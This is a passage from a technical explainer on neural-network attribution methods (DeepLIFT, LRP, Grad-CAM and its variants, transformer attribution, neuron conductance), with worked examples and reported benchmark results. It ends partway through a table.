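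There is a reason for each division, and the formula doesn't determine which reason should count. Suppose a workshop has one frame and three pairs of wheels, enough for one bicycle. The frame was the scarce part throughout, and an extra pair of wheels would have made no difference, which is a reason to give the frame all the credit. But there would be no bicycle without wheels, which is a reason to credit both.

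The choice of rule also affects profiles. If a model needs two pieces of evidence together, and one is always weaker, the Rescale rule may never show that the model needs the stronger one. RevealCancel can instead give credit to the inputs of a neuron that never fired, as it did here, and in a real network those inputs may be noise.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP, which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced, shares out the output itself and not a difference from a baseline. Its basic rule is the ε-rule:

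Rᵢ = Σⱼ xᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) × Rⱼ

Rⱼ is the relevance that neuron j has to pass down, zⱼ is its total input, and xᵢwᵢⱼ is neuron i's contribution to that total. The tiny number ε prevents division by zero. If a neuron receives 4 from one input and −1 from another, and has 6 units of relevance to pass down, the inputs get 8 and −2. Relevance passes through activation functions unchanged. A variant called the γ-rule gives extra weight to positive contributions, which reduces noise in some image models.

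LRP aims for conservation, meaning that the relevance in every layer adds up to the output. If a neuron's constant (bias) term receives a share of the relevance like any other input, the features' scores no longer add up to the output. Alternatively, the rule can leave the constant out and divide all the relevance among the inputs.

Ancona and colleagues proved that gradient × input, the ε-rule and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule are all the same backward calculation with one number changed. At each activation function f, where backpropagation uses the slope, they use the following:

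| Method | Number used at an activation function | Final step |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | f′(z), the slope | Multiply by the input |
| LRP, ε-rule | f(z) / z | Multiply by the input |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | (f(z) − f(z′)) / (z − z′) | Multiply by input minus baseline |

z is the neuron's total input, and z′ is its total input on the baseline. The proof assigns constants their share of relevance and omits ε.

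For a ReLU, f(z)/z is 1 when z is positive and 0 when it is negative, like its slope. The ε-rule is therefore the same as gradient × input in any network that uses only ReLU activations, as Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) had already shown in *Not Just A Black Box*, the first paper on DeepLIFT. So the ε-rule does not solve saturation in these networks, although Sundararajan and colleagues list LRP among the methods that do. For example, it gives both inputs 0 when the network y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) is saturated.

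The ε-rule matches DeepLIFT with a zero baseline if the network has no constants and f(0) = 0, because every z′ is then zero. In a ReLU network without constants, all three methods give the same result, and so does Integrated Gradients, because no ReLU switches on or off between zero and the input. This is why four different calculations gave the same answer for min(a, b), while RevealCancel gave a different one.

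With other activation functions, the methods can differ widely. A sigmoid outputs 0.5 at z = 0, so at z = 0.01 the ratio f(z)/z is about 50, while the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that the ε-rule then concentrates the attribution on a few features and fails to produce meaningful results.

DeepLIFT is closely related to Integrated Gradients, but it averages the slope at each activation function separately instead of averaging the slope of the whole network. Ancona and colleagues found the two methods' scores very highly correlated in most of their tests, and recommend DeepLIFT as a faster approximation of Integrated Gradients. The exception was a recurrent text network with gates, which multiply activations together. With a baseline of zero, for example, the product ReLU(a − 1) × ReLU(b) equals 3 at a = 2 and b = 3, but the formula in the table gives a and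 b 3 each, a total of 6. The 2016 version of DeepLIFT has a rule for products that gives each input 1.5, so the fault lies in the formulation that Ancona and colleagues tested, not in propagating differences.

### Same function, different scores

DeepLIFT, as noted earlier, breaks implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with two small networks:

f = ReLU(ReLU(a) − 1 − ReLU(b))

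g = ReLU(ReLU(a − 1) − ReLU(b))

The expressions inside the outer ReLU differ only when a is below 1, and in that case both networks output 0. They therefore compute the same function. At a = 3 and b = 1, with a baseline of zero, both output 1, but the methods divide it as follows:

| Method | a in f | b in f | a in g | b in g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
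| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −1 |
| LRP, constants left out | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −1 |
| LRP, constants take a share | 3 | −1 | 3 | −1 |

In f, the network subtracts 1 after combining a and b. The input to the outer ReLU rises by 2 but its output rises by only 1, so its multiplier of 0.5 halves both scores. In g, the network subtracts 1 from a before combining it with b, which reduces a's score from 3 to 2 and leaves b's unchanged.

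Sundararajan and colleagues attribute this problem to the chain rule, which they say fails for average slopes. The rule does hold in a single chain of neurons, because the intermediate differences cancel. The problem arises when a neuron combines several inputs, because DeepLIFT's rules then spread the effect of a threshold over whichever inputs have already been combined.

The table also shows that LRP's breach depends on how it treats constants. If constants receive a share of the relevance, the ε-rule equals gradient × input in both networks, and gradients depend only on the function. Many users prefer to exclude constants so that the scores add up. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) does this when scoring tokens in models that handle both text and images, on the grounds that a constant carries no information about the input.

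This is a serious problem for a behavioural fingerprint. Two models that behave identically on every input could have different DeepLIFT profiles, one scoring *a* three times as high as *b* and the other only twice as high. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that training can produce different weights for the same function, so the problem could arise even between two models with the same architecture. For example, many image networks use batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations. Engineers can merge this step into the preceding layer without changing any output, but doing so can change the LRP scores. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual remedy for image networks, which is to merge the step before calculating any scores. Anyone comparing DeepLIFT or LRP profiles should at least do this for both models.

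### The original tests

Shrikumar and colleagues tested DeepLIFT in 2017 on a network that recognised handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy. They tried to turn one digit into another by erasing pixels, for example an 8 into a 3 or a 6. They ranked pixels by their score for the original digit minus their score for the target, and erased up to 157 pixels (20% of the image). On 1,000 images, DeepLIFT with the RevealCancel rule shifted the network's preference towards the target more than the gradient-based methods did. Using the Rescale rule instead in some layers made the results worse. Integrated Gradients did about as well as gradient × input, which suggests that saturation was rare in this network.

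The other test used artificial DNA, where the right answer was known. Each 200-letter sequence had zero to three copies of each of two patterns, which the proteins GATA1 and TAL1 bind to. A quarter of the sequences contained both patterns, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1, and a quarter neither. The network was trained to predict whether each pattern was present and whether both were. A good method should give both patterns high scores for the "both" output.

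Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and the Rescale rule sometimes gave a clear TAL1 pattern a score of zero or less for this output, but RevealCancel never did. Gradient × input also had the threshold problem. Its scores jumped once a pattern matched well enough, then hardly distinguished good matches from excellent ones. The cleanest results came from using RevealCancel in the final, fully connected layer and the Rescale rule in the convolutional layers, whose silent neurons probably carried only noise. In the 2016 version of the experiment, gradient × input missed the GATA pattern altogether, with a network that scored 0.907 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

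The DNA test favours RevealCancel, because its inventors designed the rule for minimums and "both patterns are present" is very nearly a minimum. The test is good evidence that RevealCancel works when a network needs two things together, but weaker evidence that it works on photographs. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) used 1,000 ImageNet photographs to measure infidelity, the error in predicting from the attributions how the output will change when the image does. On the classifier ResNet50, infidelity averaged 83 for the plain gradient, 73 for DeepLIFT, 67 for Integrated Gradients and 6 for the paper's own method, which replaces the ReLU's on/off switch with a gradual one during the backward pass. The results varied greatly between images, but neither DeepLIFT nor Integrated Gradients came first on any of five main measures, on any of three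 networks.

### Transformers

Most recent work on propagation concerns transformers, which contain operations that the original rules did not cover. Attention multiplies value vectors by weights from a softmax, and both the vectors and the weights depend on the input. Normalisation layers divide activations by a measure of their spread. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention and normalisation as the main reasons for unreliable scores. It addressed this by treating the attention weights and the divisor as constants, as Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*. Relevance then flows back through the value vectors but not through the calculation of the attention weights.

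Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, added rules for that calculation:

- When two numbers are multiplied, each gets half of the relevance.
- At a softmax, input i gets xᵢ(Rᵢ − sᵢΣⱼRⱼ), where xᵢ is its value, sᵢ is its weight after the softmax, and the R terms are the relevance arriving from above. This is gradient × input for that one step.
- Relevance passes through the division in a normalisation layer unchanged. A straight-line approximation at the actual input would lose about 99% of it to a constant.

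The softmax rule does not conserve relevance. Achtibat and colleagues argue that it should not, because a softmax outputs equal weights even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output behaves like a constant.

They tested the scores by replacing parts of the input, starting with the most relevant in one run and the least relevant in another, and measuring the gap between the two resulting curves, where a larger gap is better.

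| Method | Vision transformer, photographs | Llama 2-7B, Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 | 4.05 |
| LRP with constant attention weights | 2.53 | 7.85 |
| The same with the γ-rule | 6.06 | not tested |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 10.93 |

The new attention rules clearly help with the language model. On photographs, almost all of the improvement comes from the γ-rule, which AttnLRP also uses there.

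AttnLRP does not outperform the older LRP rules, which hold attention weights constant, in every language model. Arras and colleagues had models choose between singular and plural verbs, and checked whether the verb's subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. In Llama 3.2 1B, AttnLRP found the subject 88% of the time and the older rules 69%. In the small version of GPT-2, AttnLRP found it 71% of the time and the older rules 74%, while ALTI-Logit, a method that adds up each layer's contribution to the logit, reached 87%. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking changed between models with such similar components. The test also assumes that a model that picks the right verb uses the subject to do so.

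AttnLRP's rule for products breaks implementation invariance again. An example from You and colleagues is the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network multiplies 2 and 3 first, the final step assigns 12 to the 4 and 12 to the pair, so 2, 3 and 4 receive scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 and 4 first, the scores are 12, 6 and 6. The scores also changed between two simplified attention networks that shared all their weights and differed only in the order of multiplication. The correlation between the two networks' scores was 0.79 for AttnLRP and 1 for Integrated Gradients. These networks had no softmax, and in a standard transformer the softmax prevents this particular reordering.

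You et al. also compared the scores with the effect of removing one token at a time from film reviews, using BERT. On short reviews, the correlation was 0.52 for LRP with constant attention weights, 0.22 for AttnLRP and −0.05 for Integrated Gradients. On longer reviews, the two LRP variants scored 0.26 and 0.25. They suspect that AttnLRP's softmax rule explains its lower correlation on short reviews, because a straight-line approximation is a poor guide to what happens when a token is removed completely. But removing single tokens is not a neutral standard, since it would give both inputs 0 in the saturated network at the start of this section, where DeepLIFT's 0.5 each seems the better answer.

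Researchers are still extending LRP. *Revisiting LRP* reports that earlier versions for transformers ignored positional encoding, the signal that marks each token's position, which broke conservation. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies the rules to the basic operations that software already records for backpropagation, so LRP no longer has to be rewritten for each architecture.

*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) turns such scores into a profile by calculating AttnLRP-style scores for a forecasting model on many inputs and averaging their absolute values into one number per variable. It uses this number as a stand-in for the average squared gradient, which measures sensitivity. But each score is the input multiplied by a modified gradient, so a variable with large values can rank high even if the forecast is not very sensitive to it. Putting all variables on the same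 scale first would reduce this risk.

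## What does a Grad-CAM heatmap show?

Grad-CAM scores each position in a late layer of the network and stretches the result over the photograph, whereas DeepLIFT and LRP pass scores all the way down to the pixels. Grad-CAM's heatmap is coarse, but it depends clearly on the class. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues got one map that covered the cat and another that covered the dog, while the pixel-level methods they compared gave nearly identical pictures for both classes.

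### Feature maps and class activation mapping

A convolutional network applies small filters at every position of an image. Each filter produces a grid of activations, called a feature map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Early filters tend to respond to edges and colours, and later ones to parts of objects. The feature maps also shrink from layer to layer. In VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, a 224 × 224 pixel photograph is reduced to 14 × 14 cells in the last feature maps, so each cell corresponds to a 16 × 16 pixel square.

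Grad-CAM generalises class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. CAM needs a network that averages each of its last feature maps into one number, a step called global average pooling, and then computes each logit as a weighted sum of these averages. The order of averaging and summing makes no difference, so one can apply the same weights to the maps themselves:

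M(i, j) = Σₖ wₖAₖ(i, j)

Aₖ(i, j) is the activation of map k at position (i, j), and wₖ is the weight that connects map k to the class. The average of M over all positions is the logit, apart from any constant, so M shows how much each position contributes to it.

Many networks of the time did not end this way, so Zhou and colleagues replaced the last layers of several and retrained them, which usually lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points. Their best network located objects in ImageNet photographs with a 37.1% error rate, compared with 46.4% for Simonyan and colleagues' gradient maps, though some of the improvement came from a hand-tuned rule for drawing boxes.

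### Grad-CAM step by step

Selvaraju and colleagues avoided the retraining by using gradients to find the weights:

1. Run the network on the image and record the feature maps of the last convolutional layer.
2. Choose a class and calculate the gradient of its logit with respect to every activation in those maps.
3. Average the gradients over all positions in each map. The result is the map's weight.
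4. Multiply each map by its weight and add the maps together.
5. Replace negative totals with zero.
6. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image and rescale the values, usually to between 0 and 1.

In symbols, with y for the logit and Z for the number of positions:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

L(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ(i, j))

In a network built for CAM, the gradient for map k is wₖ/Z at every position, where wₖ is CAM's weight for that map and Z is the number of positions. Grad-CAM gives the same heatmap as CAM in such a network, because rescaling the heatmap removes the constant factor 1/Z. On VGG-16, Grad-CAM's error rate in locating the object for the network's top prediction was 56.5%, against 57.2% for CAM. CAM also needed a retrained VGG, which raised the classification error from 30.4% to 33.4%.

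Each term in the sum is a gradient times an activation, so Grad-CAM resembles gradient × input applied to feature maps instead of pixels. The difference is that Grad-CAM first averages the gradients over each feature map (step 3). Its implicit baseline is all-zero feature maps.

### What the averaging hides

Suppose a network has two final feature maps of 2 × 2 cells, and one linear layer computes the logit from all eight activations. The gradients are the layer's weights, so each activation's true contribution to the logit is the activation times its gradient.

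| Position | Map 1: activation, gradient | Map 2: activation, gradient | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1, 4 | 0, −2 | 4 |
| Top right | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0, 0 | 0, −2 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0, 0 | 2, 4 | 8 |

The average gradient is 1 for map 1 and 0 for map 2. Grad-CAM therefore shows 1 at top left and 0 at bottom right, even though the bottom-right position supplied two-thirds of the logit. The negative gradients in map 2 cancelled the positive one, although the map was not active where they occurred.

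Draelos and Carin (2020) identified this problem in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient instead of the average gradient, then adds up the maps, which gives 4 and 8 here. They proved that if a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer, HiResCAM's scores are exactly the terms the network adds up to get the logit, apart from the constant.

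LayerCAM, from Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, also uses the gradient at each position, but sets negative gradients to zero first. It gives 4 and 8 too. The two methods differ if map 2 also has an activation of 1 at top left, where its gradient is −2:

| Method | Top left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|
| True contribution | 2 | 8 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 0 |
| HiResCAM | 2 | 8 |
| LayerCAM | 4 | 8 |

LayerCAM ignores the evidence against the class at top left, so it shows twice the true contribution.

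Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same heatmap when each map's gradient is the same at every position. This holds at the last convolutional layer of any network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, including standard ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets. LayerCAM matches them only if no active map has a negative weight. In networks with several layers after the feature maps, such as VGG-16, none of these methods has a guarantee. In these networks, HiResCAM is an ordinary gradient × activation score and can miss saturated features.

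Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM with HiResCAM on versions of ResNet and DenseNet without the pooling step, where the two methods differ. Grad-CAM's heatmaps did not match the networks' actual calculations for any of the 20 object classes. They then asked 42 online workers to compare 250 pairs of heatmaps, with five answers to each question. For most classes, the workers more often judged Grad-CAM's highlights bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. For dogs, they judged Grad-CAM's highlight bigger in 71% of comparisons and HiResCAM's in 14%.

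Grad-CAM's maps overlapped slightly better with the outlines of objects than HiResCAM's did, scoring 31.8 against 29.1 on the ResNet. Draelos and Carin argue that this overlap doesn't measure whether an explanation is correct, because a network may rely on things outside the object. In two chest CT scans, Grad-CAM made it look as if a network had diagnosed lung abnormalities from the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

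### Grad-CAM++

Averaging the gradients also makes small objects fainter in the heatmap. *Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of three feature maps with 80 cells each, which detect parts of an object in 15, 4 and 2 cells. If the gradient is 1 in the active cells and 0 elsewhere, the maps get weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, and the smallest part almost disappears. Grad-CAM++ instead uses a weighted sum of the positive gradients, with coefficients meant to make all three parts equally visible.

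In *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, Lerma and Lucas (2022) describe several errors in the derivation of those coefficients. For example, the derivation uses one equation per class to solve for a much larger number of unknowns. In practice, the coefficients hardly varied. They ranged from about 0.48 to 0.53 for one photograph on VGG-16, and the pattern held across 10,000 images, apart from a few enormous outliers caused by dividing by numbers close to zero.

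If the coefficients are nearly equal, Grad-CAM++ is nearly the same as Grad-CAM with the negative gradients removed before averaging. This helps in the first 2 × 2 example, where both maps would get a weight of 1 and the heatmap would show 1 and 2, the right proportion. But the three maps of Chattopadhyay and colleagues would stay in the ratio 15 : 4 : 2, so small parts would still look faint.

### Detail, position and opposing evidence

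A 14 × 14 heatmap can show that the network used the cat, but it is too coarse to show whether the network used the stripes. Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by enlarging the heatmap and multiplying it, pixel by pixel, by a map from guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation modifies the gradient by passing only positive values back through each ReLU. With this added detail, Selvaraju and colleagues could see the stripes that distinguish a tiger cat. However, Draelos and Carin cite evidence that such pictures remain convincing even when the network's weights are random.

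LayerCAM gets its detail from earlier layers, whose feature maps are larger. Averaging is especially harmful in these layers, because the same edge or colour may support a class in one part of the image and count against it in another. Jiang and colleagues combine maps from several layers, so that late layers locate the object roughly and early ones add detail. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 related methods, warns that higher resolution doesn't necessarily make an explanation better, since it may only show the wrong evidence in more detail.

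Enlarging the grid also assumes that a position in a late layer corresponds to the same position in the photograph. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls this "a huge leap of trust", though it adds that convolutional networks roughly preserve location from layer to layer. Each late activation depends on a region of the image, its receptive field, which can be much larger than the square that the heatmap colours in. HiResCAM's guarantee doesn't solve this problem because it applies only to positions in the feature maps, not to pixels.

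Step 5 removes evidence against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues dropped negative totals because those positions probably belong to other classes, and because the maps located objects less well with them included. This makes sense for locating an object, but the discarded evidence may matter more to someone who wants to know why the network was unsure. Reversing the sign of the gradients produces a separate map of that evidence, highlighting regions whose removal should make the network more confident in the class.

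Rescaling also removes the absolute size of each contribution. The brightest cell gets a value of 1 whether it contributed a lot to the logit or almost nothing, so equally red patches in two photographs may not be equally important. A profile made by averaging rescaled heatmaps therefore gives every photograph a similar influence, however strongly the network responded to it.

A map for one class also includes features that similar classes share. Finer-CAM, one of the methods in the review by Eshghi and colleagues, instead explains the difference between two logits. For a bird classifier, it highlights the regions that favour one species over its closest rival, and it located the birds better than the standard maps did. The resulting map depends on the choice of rival, much as Integrated Gradients depends on its baseline.

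### The original human studies

Selvaraju and colleagues tested their visualizations in two studies with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The visualizations came from two classifiers, AlexNet and the more accurate VGG-16. Both studies showed people Guided Grad-CAM pictures rather than plain Grad-CAM heatmaps.

One study tested whether people could tell which category a visualization was meant to explain. Each photograph contained objects from exactly two categories, such as a person and a horse. The researchers used four methods to make visualizations for 90 image-category pairs, showed them to 43 workers, and collected nine answers per visualization. Workers named the right category 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation alone. The improvement is large, but 61% is modest, since guessing between two categories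 would be right about half the time.

The better-known study tested whether people could tell a stronger network from a weaker one. VGG-16 was the stronger, with an average precision of 79.09 on the test images, compared with 69.20 for AlexNet. The researchers used only photographs that both networks had classified correctly, so that people could not judge the networks by their predictions. They showed 54 workers a picture from each network side by side, in varying order, and asked which network seemed more reliable. Scores ran from −2 (AlexNet clearly more reliable) to 2 (VGG-16 clearly more reliable).

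| Pictures shown | Average score for VGG-16 |
|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 1.00 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 1.27 |

People with no training had therefore picked out the better network from pictures of its correct decisions. This is an early hint that heatmaps carry information about a model as a whole, which a behavioural fingerprint would need. But guided backpropagation alone produced most of the effect, and adding Grad-CAM raised the score by only 0.27. The study also compared only one pair of networks, which differ in architecture as well as accuracy. Workers may have preferred VGG-16 because its pictures looked tidier, and the study did not test whether the more accurate network in another pair would also produce tidier pictures.

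### Vision transformers

A vision transformer has no convolutional feature maps. It cuts the image into patches, typically 16 × 16 pixels, and turns each into a token. The standard design adds a class token, which collects information from the patches and is the only token the final classifier receives.

To apply Grad-CAM to a vision transformer, engineers discard the class token's activations and arrange the patch tokens back into a grid. The values at each position in the tokens' vectors then form one feature map, and the calculation continues as before. However, the classifier uses only the class token, so the patch tokens in the last block's output don't affect the logit and their gradient is zero. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, therefore take the activations at the start of the last block, before attention passes information from the patch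 tokens to the class token.

*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists six places within each transformer block that could supply the activations. The user must also choose a block, decide whether to average the patches' gradients or use the class token's gradient, and sometimes decide how to combine attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer. These choices allow well over 100 plausible heatmaps for one photograph and one model. In an example with a terrier, some maps covered the dog, some covered its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. Middle layers often produced more believable maps than the last layer.

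Few papers specify which map they used. Wall and colleagues examined 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers. Of these, 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, and 13 cited no earlier work on Grad-CAM. Only 26 justified their adaptation or explicitly relied on a paper that had made one. When a paper omits this information, a reader cannot reproduce its heatmaps or rule out that the researchers chose the most convincing map, though the omission does not show that the heatmaps are wrong.

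Nishankar and colleagues fixed one setting per architecture and tested eight networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They measured how often the heatmap's highest point fell inside a box around the object, and what share of the heatmap's total fell inside the object's exact outline. These are some of the results for Grad-CAM:

| Network | Highest point inside the box | Share inside the outline |
|---|---|---|
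| ResNet-50, convolutional | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16, standard vision transformer | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Swin-B, attention within local windows | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| EfficientViT-B2, linear attention | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| Random baseline | 0.61 | 0.18 |

The box test is easy because the objects are large and usually central. Swin-B scored perfectly even though only about half of its heatmap was on the object. EfficientViT uses a form of attention that needs less computation and lets every position draw on the whole image, and its final activations varied much less across positions than Swin-B's. Nishankar and colleagues attribute EfficientViT's failure to this, which would mean that a position in the last layer no longer corresponds to a position in the photograph. The networks also differ in size, so we cannot attribute the whole gap to architecture from this experiment.

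These scores measure whether a heatmap highlights the right location, not whether the model relied on it. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) deleted the highest-scoring parts of the input to a small vision transformer and measured how much of the model's confidence remained, so a lower score is better. Grad-CAM scored 0.492, no better than a random ranking at 0.480. Attention rollout, which combines attention weights across all the layers, scored 0.221. Grad-CAM's poor result may come partly from applying it to the last layer, where Wall and colleagues found that maps can be nearly blank.

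Several newer methods combine attention with gradients instead of treating tokens as feature maps. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, describes Grad-SAM, which weights attention maps by the gradient of the class score, and Gradient Attention Rollout, which also follows attention across layers. Both produce class-specific maps, which attention weights alone do not provide.

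### Models that combine images and text

Grad-CAM works with any output that has a gradient, so Selvaraju and colleagues also applied it to image captioning and to answering questions about images. When they asked a model for the colour of a fire hydrant, the map for the answer "red" highlighted the hydrant's red base, and the map for "yellow" highlighted its yellow cap. Across 1,374 questions, the correlation between such maps and where people looked was only 0.136, but above chance.

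Some newer models use cross-attention, in which text tokens take in information from image tokens. The attention weights form a table with a row for each word and a column for each image patch. Wall and colleagues describe turning a row into a heatmap by weighting it by the average gradient in each attention head, adding up the heads, dropping negative values, and arranging the patches in a grid. This gives a separate map for every word. Grad-CAM has to use the attention weights or the image tokens that enter the layer here, because the layer's outputs correspond to words rather than positions in the image. In tests with BLIP, a model that judges whether a caption fits a picture, the highlighted region changed considerably with the word and the layer.

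CLIP, another widely used model, processes the image and the text separately and then scores their similarity. Grad-CAM can explain this score, but Eshghi and colleagues point out that the heatmap depends on how the user words the text. They add that some recent methods sharpen their maps using a second model, such as SAM, which is trained to outline objects. The crisp edges then partly reflect what SAM has learned, so a profile built from these maps would describe both models.

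## How is the importance of a neuron calculated?

Grad-CAM multiplies hidden activations by their gradients and sums the products at each position to show which regions of an image support the prediction. Summing the products for each neuron instead shows which parts of the network contribute to the prediction. In a convolutional network, researchers usually score a whole filter by summing over all positions in its feature map. In a language model, they score attention heads or the neurons in the MLP layers, which alternate with the attention layers.

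### Activation and importance

The easiest measure of a neuron's importance is its activation, but a strongly active neuron may have little effect on the output because the weights leading out of it can be close to zero. A ReLU activation is also never negative, so it doesn't indicate whether the neuron raised or lowered the output. And a neuron that is equally active on every input can't be the reason one input got a higher score than another.

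A neuron can matter a lot even when it is inactive. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added a vector for a concept, such as "bread", to the activations of the language model Gemma 3 27B and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. They found "gate" features (learned units that stand in for groups of neurons) that promote the default answer "No". When the researchers injected a concept, other features suppressed these gates. The gates therefore help produce a "Yes" by switching off, so they would be missing from a list of the most active features.

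### Conductance, internal influence and DeepLIFT

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, divided up Integrated Gradients according to the neurons that the attribution flows through. By the chain rule, the gradient of the output with respect to an input is a sum with one term for each neuron in a hidden layer. Keeping only the term for neuron y gives that neuron's conductance:

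Cond(y) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂y × ∂y/∂xᵢ dα

The first derivative measures how strongly the output responds to the neuron, and the second measures how strongly the neuron responds to input i. Both vary along the straight path from the baseline x′ to the input x. Without the sum over i, the formula gives the part of input i's attribution that flows through y.

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, proved that the formula reduces to a simpler one:

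Cond(y) = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂y × dy/dα dα

Conductance multiplies the change in the neuron's activation at each small step along the path by the output's slope with respect to that neuron, and adds up the products. This is Integrated Gradients applied to the hidden layer, except that the hidden activations follow whatever curve the network produces instead of a straight line. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) adds that the same calculation works for a group of neurons in one layer or a chain of neurons across several.

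The conductances of all the neurons in a layer add up to f(x) − f(x′) if every route from input to output passes through that layer. In a transformer, much of the information bypasses each MLP layer through skip connections, so the neurons in one layer account for only part of this difference. Adding scores from successive layers can count the same contribution more than once.

Internal influence, which Klas Leino and colleagues proposed in 2018, averages the slope ∂f/∂y along the same path but leaves out the change in activation, so it measures sensitivity rather than contribution. DeepLIFT needs no new formula because its backward pass already computes a contribution for every hidden neuron on the way to the inputs.

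For example, a network might take one number x and have three hidden neurons, with activations h₁ = 4x, h₂ = x and h₃ = 10. Its output is min(h₁, 2) − h₂ + h₃. Changing x from a baseline of 0 to an input of 1 raises the output from 10 to 11.

| Measure | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation at x = 1 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| Gradient × activation | 0 | −1 | 10 |
| Internal influence | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |
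| Conductance | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 2 | −1 | 0 |

Gradient × activation gives h₃ a score of 10, which is how much the output would fall if h₃ were deleted. But h₃ has the same activation at the baseline, so it contributes nothing to the rise from 10 to 11, and its conductance is 0. Gradient × activation also misses h₁, whose effect is saturated at x = 1. Only the conductance and DeepLIFT scores add up to the output's change of 1.

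A neuron's internal influence can have the opposite sign to its contribution. Dhamdhere and colleagues give the example of a hidden neuron that computes −x and an output that copies it. At x = 1, the neuron has lowered the output from 0 to −1, but its internal influence is +1. That value correctly measures the output's sensitivity to the neuron, since raising the neuron's value would raise the output, but it is misleading as a measure of the neuron's contribution.

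### Tests against ablation

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared four measures of importance on Inception, an image classifier, and on a small network that classifies the sentiment of reviews. They switched off high-scoring filters one at a time and correlated each filter's score with the resulting drop in the output. They used 100 inputs for each network. For Inception, they limited the number because their implementation of conductance was slow.

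In a separate test on Inception, they used the filters to distinguish five classes of photograph. For each measure, they selected the filters with the highest total scores on the training images and trained a linear classifier on those filters alone. The accuracies below combine results from four groups of five classes. Random guessing within a group would be right 20% of the time.

| Measure | Correlation with ablation, Inception | Correlation with ablation, sentiment | Accuracy with 5 filters | Accuracy with 20 filters |
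|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 | 47% | 60% |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | −0.43 | 49% | 73% |
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 0.99 | 57% | 84% |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 | 69% | 88% |

Activation does badly throughout. Internal influence fails on the sentiment network because it leaves out the scale of the word embeddings, whose values are mostly negative in that network.

Gradient × activation predicts the effect of ablation better than conductance does. Dhamdhere and colleagues call this an artefact, because removing one filter at a time is much like measuring a slope. That seems a little unfair, since removing a filter sets its activation to zero, and gradient × activation estimates exactly that effect. It is probably the better method for predicting what happens when a single filter is missing. Conductance was better at picking out a handful of filters that characterise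 a class, which is closer to the purpose of an attribution profile.

The conductance scores also identified filters that the classifier depended on. Removing an average of 3.7 of Inception's 5,484 filters, chosen by conductance, was enough to change its prediction, and no image needed more than 16. When Dhamdhere and colleagues removed the top ten filters by internal influence instead, only 5 of the 100 predictions changed.

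Shrikumar and colleagues used a stricter test, in which the scores had to predict the size of an effect, not just correlate with it. In the digit classifier from the 2017 DeepLIFT paper, they found the 10% of neurons in a layer whose activations differed most from their baseline values on a black image, then reset them all to those values at once. They measured the error as the difference between the actual change in the output and the sum of the neurons' scores.

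| Method | Mean error, first layer | Mean error, second layer | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × difference from baseline | 457 | 255 | 14 s |
| Conductance, 10 steps | 458 | 256 | 564 s |
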